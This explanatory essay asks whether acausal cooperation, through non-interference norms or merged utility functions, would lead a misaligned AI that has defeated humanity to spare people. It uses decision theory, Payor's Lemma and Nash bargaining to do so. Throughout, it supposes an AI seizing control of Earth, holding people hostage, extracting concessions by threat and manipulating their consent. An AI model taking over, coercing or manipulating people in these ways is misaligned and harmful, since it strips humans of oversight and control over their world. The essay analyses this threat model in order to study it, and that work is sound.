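# What acausal cooperation could offer a humanity defeated by AI: non-interference norms and merged utility functions compared

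## What is acausal cooperation, and what would a defeated humanity be asking of it?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between parties that cannot affect or contact each other. Each works out how the other is likely to decide, and that reasoning alone gives each a motive to do something the other wants. The idea draws on an old dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and on the hypothesis from cosmology that the universe, or a "multiverse" of many universes, contains far more than anyone on Earth could ever observe. Writers who accept both the reasoning and the cosmology think that civilizations could benefit one another without ever exchanging a signal.

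Some of these writers have asked whether the idea could help people who have lost control of their world to an artificial intelligence. Suppose that engineers build an AI more capable than any human, that its goals turn out to differ from theirs (a "misaligned" AI), and that it takes over. Billions of people might still be alive afterward, but the AI would hold all effective power and need nothing from them, since machines would do the work and it would already know whatever they know. "Defeated humanity" means the people living in such a world. They have no bargaining power because nothing they can give or withhold would make a difference to the AI. A general strike would not hurt the AI, and a revolt would fail.

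The AI could probably use the land, metal and sunlight that people take up. Unless it happens to care about them, it needs another reason to let them live. Acausal cooperation might provide one, if the AI cares about what agents in other parts of reality do, and if what they do depends in some way on how an AI in its position decides. The essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces such proposals back to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007. It disagrees with Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory is not going to save us. Soares doesn't oppose the underlying theory, and he helped write one of its main papers.

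### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

That paper, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, opens with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, other $1,001,000 |
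| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

Whatever the other player does, the agent earns $1,000 more by defecting. The other player can reason the same way, but if both defect, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1 million each would have got by cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares then make the other player the agent's perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, but they weigh the same considerations in the same way, and both know it.

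A follower of causal decision theory compares actions by their effects. Her choice can't change what happens in the other room, so she treats the chance that her twin cooperates as a fixed number, q. She expects $1,000,000 × q from cooperating and $1,000 more from defecting, whatever q is. She defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the action she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would conclude that her twin had too and expect a million dollars. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect only a thousand, so she cooperates.

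Distant agents would be near-copies at best, so it matters how similar they must be for this argument to work. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers players whose decisions are 80% correlated, meaning that if one cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.8. If defections match just as often, then with the payoffs in the table, cooperating is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $800,000, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 plus 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $201,000. In general, if m is what a player gains from the other's cooperation, t is what she gives up by cooperating, and p is the chance that the two choose alike, cooperation is better whenever p is greater than ½ + t/2m. With these payoffs the threshold is 50.05%. A slight resemblance can therefore be enough if helping takes little from the helper and gives the recipient a lot.

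Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, leads to cooperation by a different route. Its followers regard a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and they ask which output would have the best results everywhere that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. An agent who thinks of her choice this way cannot coherently imagine herself cooperating while her twin defects. But if her opponent follows causal decision theory, and so defects, she defects too.

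Updateless decision theory belongs to the same family, often called logical decision theories. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned its own position, and keeps to it afterwards. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a near-perfect predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. A player who has already seen tails can only lose by paying, but an updateless player pays anyway. An AI that has won control of its world is in much the same position as a player who has seen how the coin landed.

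*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing whole policies is not enough by itself. A player must also regard her twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own, because if only physical causes count, her policy has no more effect on her twin's than a single action would.

Philosophers still disagree about who is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with the same structure in which a reliable predictor replaces the twin. About 30% gave the causal theorist's answer and about 20% gave the other, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal side. Acausal cooperation therefore rests on a minority position among experts. Expert opinion matters less for a defeated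 humanity, because its fate would depend on how the AI reasons, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

### Why there would be anyone to cooperate with

Near-copies are scarce on Earth, and people here tend to have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, so the argument needs a much larger population. The universe may contain one. According to *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), even the most unlikely events happen somewhere if space is infinite and matter is uniform enough on large scales. Both conditions are necessary, since an infinite space could be empty apart from one finite island of matter. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) estimates that the nearest identical copy of any given reader is about 10^(10^29) metres away, a distance no signal will ever cross.

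The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics offers another source of partners. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum experiment happens, each in its own world. These worlds share a past and then branch apart. Some could be surviving branches, worlds with a history like ours in which humans, or an AI that shares their values, kept control. Those in control there are natural candidates to take an interest in people who lost. Physicists disagree about the interpretation, and in the informal polls that Oesterheld cites, between 10% and 50% of them favoured it.

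If there are infinitely many worlds where humans kept control and infinitely many where they lost it, counting cannot show which kind is more common. Writers on the subject instead use measure, which is how much of reality a kind of world or branch makes up. *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that each world in the many-worlds case has a coefficient in the quantum state of the universe, and that the world's measure is the squared magnitude of that coefficient. These measures add up to one. The inhabitants of a world with a tiny measure notice nothing odd about it.

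There is no agreed measure for an infinite space. The problem is similar to asking what share of the whole numbers is even. In the usual order, half of them are. But if each odd number is followed by the next two unused even numbers, the share rises to two thirds, even though the list contains the same numbers. Any claim about how much of reality the surviving branches make up depends on the choice of measure. An agent who cares about many worlds at once would multiply what happens in each by its measure, as a gambler multiplies each prize by its probability.

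Acausal cooperation requires distant partners who care about what happens far away. An AI that valued only events within its own reach would gain nothing from a favour done in another universe. The agents' decisions must also be linked, either because the agents resemble each other, as the twins do, or because each models the other's reasoning. Mutual modelling can lead to an endless loop, since A has to predict B while B is predicting A. Oesterheld notes that computer programs able to read each other's source code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that humans may be able to cooperate through resemblance, while agreements that rest on mutual simulation are probably feasible only for superhuman AI. Acausal trade is acausal cooperation in the form of an exchange, with each side doing something the other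 values.

### What the parties want

Whether the parties have anything to exchange depends on their preferences. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying all the numbers by 100 wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

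An agent values something linearly if each additional unit is worth as much to it as the last. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values the billionth as much as the first. An agent has diminishing returns if each additional unit is worth less to it than the last, as is true of food and money for most people. When one party values resources linearly and another does not, both can gain by rearranging who spends what.

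Treutlein gives an example of this. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what both of them do. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goals. Bob's returns diminish separately in each person's part of the world, where he gets the square root of twice the amount spent on his goals there. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. If instead Alice spends 2 of her units on Bob's goals, while Bob spends 2 on his own and 3 on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4. Both gain because nothing was being spent on Bob's goals in Alice's part of the world, so the first units spent on them there raised his utility a lot.

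### Shared norms or one merged utility function

Writers disagree about what cooperation would look like among many civilizations that reason like this. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects it to consist mostly of norms. The main one, which can be called a non-interference norm, is a shared rule against entering or altering what lies inside another civilization's boundary without its consent. Civilizations don't have to negotiate this rule. Each one considers what the others would endorse on reflection, finds that respect for boundaries is easy to agree on, and keeps to it. The rule restricts what a civilization may do to others but leaves it free to pursue its own goals at home. Entering without consent breaks the rule whether or not the victim could have resisted.

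Oesterheld argues that, to get the full gains from trade, all the participants should maximize the same merged utility function, a weighted sum of their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* similarly describes a single compromise function that reflects how values are distributed among the cooperators. Alice and Bob could do this without communicating. If both maximize Alice's utility plus twice Bob's, each will separately decide to spend 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which is the division just described. The "twice" is Bob's weight in the merged function. With a weight of one, he would end up with a utility of 2, less than the 3.16 he could get alone, so he would have no reason to join. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, and any bargain has to improve on it. A merged function ranks outcomes and contains no prohibitions,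 and it favours a group's survival only so far as that survival adds to the weighted total.

In 2023 Wei Dai, whose earlier work Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of their theory, asked Critch why he expected a collection of norms. Each civilization might instead work out its ultimate values, encode them as a utility function, and then merge that function with everyone else's. Dai said there seemed to be no way yet to tell which result was likelier. Critch replied that even a merger needs boundaries, since someone has to decide whether and how to merge.

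Dai also raised a darker possibility. If the risk from AI is very high and humanity is a typical civilization at its stage, then many others will also have lost control, and most of the parties to acausal cooperation may be misaligned AIs that their makers created by accident. In that case, the agents whose reasoning fixes the norms, or whose utility functions go into the merger, would mostly be in the same position as the AI that defeated humanity. A non-interference norm might or might not cover a civilization that can no longer defend its own boundaries, and a merged utility function might give little weight to people who have nothing to offer the merger.

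## What would a norm of non-interference protect?

The main case for expecting norms comes from *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023). It starts with the usual story of acausal trade, in which each side simulates the other. Humans who care about animal welfare simulate aliens who like beautiful paperclips, and the simulated aliens are simulating the humans, who are simulating them, and so on. If the trade works, the humans make some paperclips and the aliens give some animals good lives. Critch agrees that two such civilizations could have something to offer each other, but he thinks they would go about it differently.

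Simulation takes a lot of computation, and nested simulations never finish unless someone cuts them off. A written argument can refer to another argument without carrying it out in full, much as a mathematician cites a theorem without proving it again, so Critch expects civilizations to write proofs about one another instead. One reader of *Acausal normalcy* objected that simulation lets a civilization respond to what a stranger actually does, and that without it a civilization can cooperate only with those whose cooperation it can prove.

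Critch also thinks it is inefficient to trade with one partner at a time. A civilization that makes paperclips for one set of aliens gets one reward, but if it works out what many civilizations value and produces that, they can all reward it at once. Civilizations can also influence what others value or tolerate. They can agree on rules against harming bystanders, which are as easy to write down as trades, and refuse to deal on terms they want to discourage. Critch calls the result an acausal society, in which each member has something like a vote. He considers agreement about norms more important than any particular trade, and he thinks moral philosophers have long been doing a rough version of the necessary reasoning.

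### Why boundaries?

To arrive at the same norm separately, civilizations would need a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), an essay that applies the idea to morality across the cosmos, gives the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris the next day but haven't said where or when. If the city's phone network fails and both know it, they will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries is a similarly obvious choice for civilizations.

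Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Respect for a boundary depends on consent, so "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, unlike a norm of copying each season's fashions. His two examples on a cosmic scale are that aliens should obtain our consent in some way before visiting Earth, and that civilizations with no causal connection to us should obtain it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or with their other ideas and objects.

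Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, puts the definition into mathematical form. He divides the world at each moment into the interior of a living system (V, for "viscera"), the active part of its boundary, through which it acts on the outside (A), the passive part, through which the outside acts on it (P), and the environment (E). Influence that leaks inward by any other route is "infiltration", which he measures as

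I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next moment and the result is then aggregated over time. This is the extra information that the environment gives about the system's next state, once one already knows everything about its present interior and surface. If the quantity is zero, everything that came in from outside came through the passive boundary. Leakage outward has a matching measure. Real systems only approximate zero on either. Critch adds a further condition, that the interior and the boundary together make decisions which keep this whole arrangement going. A rock has a surface but makes no decisions, so it doesn't qualify.

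Something can cross a boundary without violating it. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens its membrane following its own way of making decisions, so neither has violated the other.

Strangers might settle on non-interference, rather than a rule of giving others what they want, because they could follow it without knowing each other's preferences, which can be peculiar and hard to observe. An outsider could check whether a boundary was intact using the concepts of causation and information, which any scientific civilization probably has. Critch calls this argument speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

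### Payor's Lemma

The search for shared norms can fall into the same endless loop as mutual prediction, because each civilization's support for a norm depends on what it expects from the others. Critch's answer is a short theorem by James Payor, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains using the example of a group of people deciding whether to cooperate.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". The symbol ⊢ in front of a statement means that there is a proof of it, and □ inside a statement means "it is provable that". So □x → x means that if the group can prove it will cooperate, then it will in fact cooperate. Critch calls a group of which this is true trustworthy. The lemma is:

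If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

If it is provable that the group will cooperate once it verifies its own trustworthiness, then it is provable that the group will cooperate. The proof needs two rules. The first is that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The second is that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.

| Line | Formula | Justification | In words |
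|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | Logic alone: if x is true, "if anything, then x" is true too | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1 and the two rules | If it provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | The assumption | If it is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
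| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | Line 4 and the first rule | It is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | ⊢ x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

The reasoning stops at line 6, even though each member's cooperation depended on everyone else's. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to three agents, each of which checks that the group is trustworthy before joining it, and shows that all three provably cooperate. Earlier arguments of this kind used Löb's theorem, a related result that takes about 18 lines of logic to apply. So agents can endorse one another without an endless regress, as Critch's argument requires.

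The lemma doesn't show which norm the group will endorse, because none of the proof's six lines depends on the meaning of x. The proof works equally well whether x is "everyone in the group leaves other civilizations alone" or "everyone in the group takes the planets of weaker civilizations".

Line 3 is also a large assumption, because it describes how the members are already disposed to act. An AI that invades its neighbours regardless of what it can prove about the rest of the group doesn't fit that description, and the lemma gives it no reason to change. If the group includes such an AI, the assumption fails for the whole group, and the others would have to leave it out and prove cooperation among themselves. A defeated humanity might be left out too, because a proof that the member civilizations will leave one another alone doesn't cover how they will treat outsiders unless x mentions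 them.

There is also a technical gap, because a civilization thinking about strangers it will never observe would have to work with probabilities rather than proofs. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) points out that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief and suggests that Payor's Lemma might not. The reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes this only as a possibility. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that proofs are the right model at all, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows a natural way to extend the results far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expects some other mathematical justification for this sort of cooperation to turn up.

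### Would other civilizations choose this norm?

The lemma doesn't determine what is agreed on, so the case for non-interference rests on the claim that boundaries are an obvious thing to agree on. The reviewer finds this somewhat plausible but far from clear, and complains that Critch has produced little compelling mathematics to support it. Critch had more or less conceded this in the post, where he says he is skipping the detailed argument.

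*Schelling Goodness* gives an argument for a closely related norm, against stealing. To function, any civilization needs some of its plans, stores and internal divisions to remain in place. If everyone openly praised theft, each part of the civilization would have to devote a lot of resources to guarding itself against the others. It is easy to see how a norm against stealing helps a civilization last and grow, and hard to explain how a norm in favour of stealing would. Anyone looking for the answer that most others would give will notice this asymmetry and expect the others to notice it too. The argument applies at any scale, from the chemistry inside a cell to dealings between civilizations.

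That argument is good for parties who need to get along, but weaker when one of them needs nothing from the other. If people live in fear of an AI and waste effort hiding food from it, this harms them but not the AI.

A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* raised a related problem. Civilizations that rob outsiders may treat "is stealing bad?" as two questions, and could agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from other groups is good. The essay already addresses such civilizations. It argues that they accept the norm within their own circle and can see that wider circles would need it too, so they could recognize "stealing is bad" as the common answer even if they chose not to follow it. This may preserve the norm as cosmic common knowledge, but it does little to protect people whom an AI regards as outsiders.

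The reviewer also doubts that widespread norms would look much like human morality, which reflects the peculiarities of one species on one planet. Norms among civilizations across the universe may depend on facts that nobody on Earth knows. The reviewer suggests that most civilizations might, for example, have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, in which case there would be a norm against them that we knew nothing about. Snail shells are roughly logarithmic spirals, so such a norm might even conflict with leaving Earth alone.

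*Schelling Goodness* partly answers this by asking what civilizations need to function at all, instead of guessing what aliens like. That makes boundaries a better guess than spirals. But the essay acknowledges that simple arguments can mislead. Suppose 10% of civilizations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would see only the simple reasons and guess "bad", and we might well be wrong. A superintelligent AI would be more likely than we are to find the complicated reason, whatever conclusion it supported.

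### What would the norm cover?

Suppose civilizations do converge on non-interference, and an AI that has defeated humanity accepts it. Critch doesn't analyze this case, though the reviewer thought his post implied that even a paperclip-maximizing AI would be "nice" to humans to some degree if it followed the norms.

The norm applies whether or not the victim could resist, so people who have lost every means of resistance would keep the same claim against invasion. A woman's skin is a boundary whether she commands an army or is lying in a hospital bed, and a village of 200 people has the same claim to be left alone as a country of 200 million.

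A norm of non-interference would most clearly protect people's bodies. It would forbid the AI to kill people, take them apart for their atoms or experiment on them without consent, but it wouldn't require the AI to cure them. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Davidad, a researcher who wants to build AI systems that protect natural boundaries. He accepts that such a system probably wouldn't stop people from dying of cancer, since cancer grows inside the boundary, but thinks it would prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. A non-interference norm alone would protect people less, because it would forbid the AI to release a virus but wouldn't require it to stop one that arose naturally.

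The norm would also cover people's minds. Critch suggests that if someone lets you influence her beliefs, you should give her beliefs that are true and helpful. This is important for consent, because an AI that understood people well enough could probably talk them into almost anything. If consent obtained by manipulation counted, the norm would not protect people from such an AI.

Each person can give or refuse consent for changes to her own body, but it is less clear who can do so for changes to the whole planet. Critch says only that visitors to Earth should get our consent "in some fashion". If one person's objection is enough to block a change, the AI could hardly touch anything outside the land it already occupies, but if any small group can consent for everyone, the AI only needs to find a group that is willing.

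Critch's example of visiting aliens puts the Earth inside humanity's boundary. But an AI built on Earth didn't come from outside. Its makers switched it on and may have connected it to factories and power stations, so one could argue that humanity let it in. The paramecium example offers a possible reply. When Bailey opens her membrane to exchange DNA, she isn't giving Alex permission to eat her. Similarly, people who gave an AI work to do consented to the work, not to losing their planet. The AI might still regard itself as one of Earth's inhabitants, with as good a claim to the planet as anyone. The dispute would then be within a single civilization, and the cosmic examples wouldn't settle it. People would have to rely on smaller boundaries, such as those around homes and towns.

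Sunlight is even harder for a non-interference norm to protect. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors without coming near the Earth, and everyone on Earth would freeze. In Critch's formal terms, the dimmer light would still reach people through the passive boundary, so infiltration could remain at zero while they died. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* recognizes that a living system needs a sufficiently hospitable environment to survive. But the consent condition is about crossing boundaries, and it isn't clear that ruining the environment outside them counts as crossing them.

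One commenter on the compilation described an AI that runs the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, even though the AI has respected their boundaries. The compilation's author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft. That is reasonable, but a defeated humanity may never have received such a promise.

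The account of stealing in *Schelling Goodness* would protect sunlight better. It covers taking resources without permission from any agent capable of mutual coordination, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Taking sunlight would upset such expectations, because humans have always counted on it. But the essay deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism, where everyone already anticipates the taking. An AI that took a fixed share of the harvest every year might fall under this exclusion once people had learned to plan around it.

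A non-interference norm would give humanity no right to the unclaimed galaxies. Nobody lives there, or on Mars or the asteroids, to refuse consent, so the AI could turn all of it into paperclips without breaking the norm. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay named after the paperclip-maximizing AI, distinguishes between what an agent does with spare matter and energy and how it relates to agents whose values differ from its own. The norm governs only how agents relate to each other, so it leaves spare matter to whoever gets there first. It would suit people who mainly want to go on living where they are, but those who hoped their descendants would settle the stars would lose nearly everything they hoped for.

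All of this assumes that the norm covers humans. Paramecia satisfy Critch's definition of a living system, and no civilization could farm or fight an infection if it needed the consent of every cell, so the norm must have a cut-off. The reviewer worries that humans may not be advanced enough to meet it, or that their treatment of animals has already marked them as defectors whom others may treat the same way. Humans would probably qualify if the norm required a capacity for mutual coordination, since they coordinate with one another all the time, but they might not if it required them to understand and keep the shared norms. So although humans' claim to protection doesn't shrink as they grow weaker, they could have no claim at all if the cut-off is too high.

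### What is left of the norm after a takeover?

An AI that had always followed the norm wouldn't have taken over, so any AI in charge of a defeated humanity has already broken it. Critch gives no rule for what happens after a violation.

The simplest reading of the norm treats each violation as separate, so an AI that has seized power still may not kill anyone. People would keep their lives but wouldn't recover what the AI had taken. A stricter reading would require the AI to give everything back, as courts make a thief return stolen goods even if he promises never to steal again. This would reverse the takeover, so an AI would accept it only if it had changed its mind about its reasons for taking over.

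Critch defines a boundary as a separation that actually exists and that the system inside maintains by its own decisions. After a takeover, human institutions would have very little say in what enters and leaves human territory, because the AI would decide. Humanity as a whole may then no longer meet the definition, even though each person still does. In that case the norm would stop protecting human self-government once the AI had abolished it, and would protect only people's bodies and perhaps their households. Restoring boundaries to where they stood before the violation would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the date, and conquest has moved human borders many times.

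An AI could break the norm once and keep it afterwards. It might have taken over before it had thought much about distant civilizations. Critch guesses that the norms make allowances for those who need time to work out what to endorse, since everyone would prefer not to answer for rules they couldn't have discovered in time. Or the AI might have known the norm but decided that other considerations outweighed it. *Schelling Goodness* treats its norms as counting against a plan without necessarily ruling it out. An AI might therefore commit a serious violation to gain control of the world, but not for the extra land it would gain by killing the survivors.

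Critch doesn't expect the norms to rescue anyone, and he says his post doesn't offer a solution to AI safety. He notes that humans often treat one another badly despite norms they know, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the acausal ones. He does reassure readers who fear that distant civilizations might have a rule against our survival, arguing that most species that exist want to exist and so wouldn't have agreed to one. But an AI could accept that humanity is allowed to survive without accepting any obligation to let it survive.

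## How much would humanity count in a merged utility function?

If the AI that defeated humanity follows a merged utility function, it will let people live only if their survival adds more to the weighted total of utilities than the best other use of the space and sunlight they take up. The outcome therefore depends on whose utilities are included and how much weight each gets.

### Why every member would use the same weights

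Oesterheld starts from the modest condition that if every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, the merged function should rank it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any merged function meeting this condition is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so a member could give her own utility a weight of one and everyone else's zero without breaking the condition.

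Oesterheld objects that favouring oneself wastes opportunities. Suppose two members in symmetrical positions must each choose between keeping x units of utility and giving the other slightly more than x. Both gain if both give. But if each counts her own utility even a little more than the other's, both will keep when the difference is small enough, and both will be worse off. Oesterheld had no general proof in 2017 that biased weights are wasteful. Treutlein later proved it for cases where each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each world and the available trade-offs vary smoothly.

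The example of Alice and Bob shows how resources are wasted when members weight the same utilities differently. When both gave Bob's utility a weight of two, each spent 2 units on his goals, and they ended up with utilities of 11 and 4. Suppose instead that each is a little selfish, so that Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of one and Bob gives it a weight of three. Alice then spends half a unit on his goals and he spends 4.5. Bob still gets 4, but Alice drops from 11 to 10. The last units Bob spends on his goals in his own part of the world add little, and Alice could have produced the same gain for him with fewer resources in hers. Treutlein's proof relies on the same observation, that two members who trade off the same utilities at different rates can both be better off if they shift their spending in opposite directions.

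An AI that adopted a merged utility function would use the same weights as members in other universes, which could help or hurt the people living under it. It couldn't disregard other members' wish for humans to survive just because it didn't share that wish. But it also couldn't favor humans more than the shared weights allowed, even if it was fond of them.

### Where the weights come from

Giving everyone's utility function equal weight can be unfair because the units of utility are arbitrary. If someone multiplied all of Bob's numbers by 100, his wishes would count 100 times as much in an unweighted sum. One remedy is to rescale each member's utilities so that the worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Oesterheld points out that some members would then be better off not joining. If a beggar and a millionaire with different tastes merge on these terms, the millionaire spends half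 her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back.

Another remedy, which Oesterheld considered promising, is variance normalization. It rescales the utilities so that each varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein rejects it using a small game. If two players each pursue their own goals, both get 0. The first player can make a sacrifice that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the second player's by 3, but the second can do nothing to help the first. The two utilities already vary equally, so normalization gives them equal weights, and the sum is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice. She then gets −1, when she could have refused and got 0. Treutlein concludes that the weights can't come from normalizing utilities alone, since a rational party joins a merger only if it expects to gain. A defeated humanity is in much the same position as the second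 player, because others can help it but it can't help them.

Treutlein would rather choose the outcome first and work out afterwards which weights produce it. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It takes each party's gain over the disagreement point and picks the outcome for which the product of these gains is largest:

maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

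u is what a party gets under the agreement, and d is what it gets without one. The rule considers only outcomes in which no party gets less than its d. The choice of units doesn't affect which outcome the rule picks, because multiplying one party's utility by 100 multiplies the product for every possible outcome by 100.

Parties that can't communicate need a rule that others are likely to choose too. Treutlein thinks this one qualifies because a few simple axioms single it out and models of bargaining by alternating offers also lead to it. He also reports that searches for it turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, though he admits that Nash's fame may partly explain this. Under this rule, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. A weight of about 1.92 on Bob's utility produces this division.

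Under the Nash rule, power affects the result through the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of a resource. The first gets a share x and has a utility of 2x, and the second gets the rest and has a utility of 1 − x. The plain sum of their utilities is 1 + x, which is highest when x is 1, so maximizing it gives the first party everything. The Nash rule gives a different result. If the resource would go to waste without an agreement, both disagreement payoffs are zero, and the rule maximizes the product of the two utilities, 2x(1 − x). This is highest when x is ½, so each party gets half.

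Now suppose the first party would keep nine tenths without an agreement and only the last tenth would go to waste. The rule splits that tenth evenly, so the second party gets 0.05. If the first party already holds the whole unit, it can't gain from any agreement, and the second party gets nothing under either rule. An AI that has taken over the Earth is in this first party's position.

Treutlein doesn't settle what the disagreement point should be. The natural candidate is what happens when everyone pursues their own goals. Nash proposed another, in which each party chooses what it would do after a breakdown so as to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that this can leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. An AI with billions of hostages could exploit such a rule. Sparing people is a real concession to members who care about them if the AI would otherwise have cleared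 the Earth for metal, but if it would kill them only to get better terms, it is making a threat. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to threats, and suspects that threats matter even less among parties that never communicate. But to tell whether the AI is making a threat, distant members would have to infer what it would have done anyway.

### Does a party with nothing to offer count?

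If Bob loses his 5 units, Alice could still fulfil some of his wishes, but he can't do anything for her. Without an agreement, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 0. Anything she spends on him takes her below 10, so under the Nash rule she spends nothing on him, which corresponds to giving his utility function a weight of zero. Other ways of setting the weights have similar results. Oesterheld would probably want the gains to be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's post weights value systems by how common and how powerful their supporters are.

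Even a party with something to offer may be left out. Treutlein describes three players who would each get 3 on their own. The first two can raise each other to 5. They can also do a lot for the third, who can do little for them. The Nash rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the player who contributes least gains most. The first two would do better to make their own deal, which gives them 5 each and leaves the third with 3.

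A deal between two parties can also hurt a third. In another of Treutlein's examples, one player gets 15 while the other two pursue their separate goals, which happen to benefit him. Once they switch to a shared goal, he gets at most 5. The same could happen to people whom an AI had kept alive because of a quirk in its goals. If the AI merged with distant AIs that lacked the quirk, its preference for keeping humans might become too small a part of the total to matter.

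Oesterheld illustrates an opposing argument with a long line of people who all reason alike. Each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person, and nobody knows her own place in line. If she gives, the person before her has probably given too, so she can expect $5. If she keeps her money, the person before her has probably done the same, so she has only $2. So everyone gives, without getting or needing repayment from the person they help. The last person in line receives $5 even though he can't do anything for anyone.

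A defeated humanity would be the weakest party. On this argument, the AI would spare people because its own generosity to the helpless is evidence that other agents, who can do things the AI wants, are generous too. Oesterheld applies the idea to an advanced civilization that discovers a primitive one with weak defences. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. He thinks the leader should ignore them if decisions across civilizations are correlated strongly enough.

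The argument weakens when people know their places. The first person in line has nobody before her, so she keeps her money. The second can foresee this and keeps his, and so on down the line. An AI that has conquered one planet knows that it isn't last in line, but it doesn't know that it is first, since there may be far stronger agents elsewhere, and it may want things in places it can never reach.

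An AI that already has power can more easily exclude agents who have none. Oesterheld accepts that cooperators can safely ignore agents who don't reason acausally at all, since each cooperator knows that such a rule will never be used against her. He warns against narrower rules, because an agent who looks for convenient ways to exclude others has reason to expect that others are doing the same to it. "Ignore those who have no power" is narrower, but an agent that already has power can be nearly as sure that the rule won't exclude it. An updateless agent would be less comfortable with the rule, because it chose its policy before it knew whether it would have any power. The rule is also riskier if power is a matter of degree, because an AI with one solar system may be negligible next to one with a million galaxies.

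Soares doubts that other agents would punish an AI for exploiting the helpless. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he compares a partner who cooperates no matter what to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An agent that follows a logical decision theory will normally defect against the rock. It might cooperate if most of the agents it expected to deal with, counted by wealth, would hold the defection against it. But they would have to offer something the AI valued more than what it gained by defecting, and Soares thinks they couldn't. In his example, however, the AI stands to gain half of the universe within its reach. It would give up far less by leaving one planet alone, so a few disapproving trading partners might be enough to persuade it.

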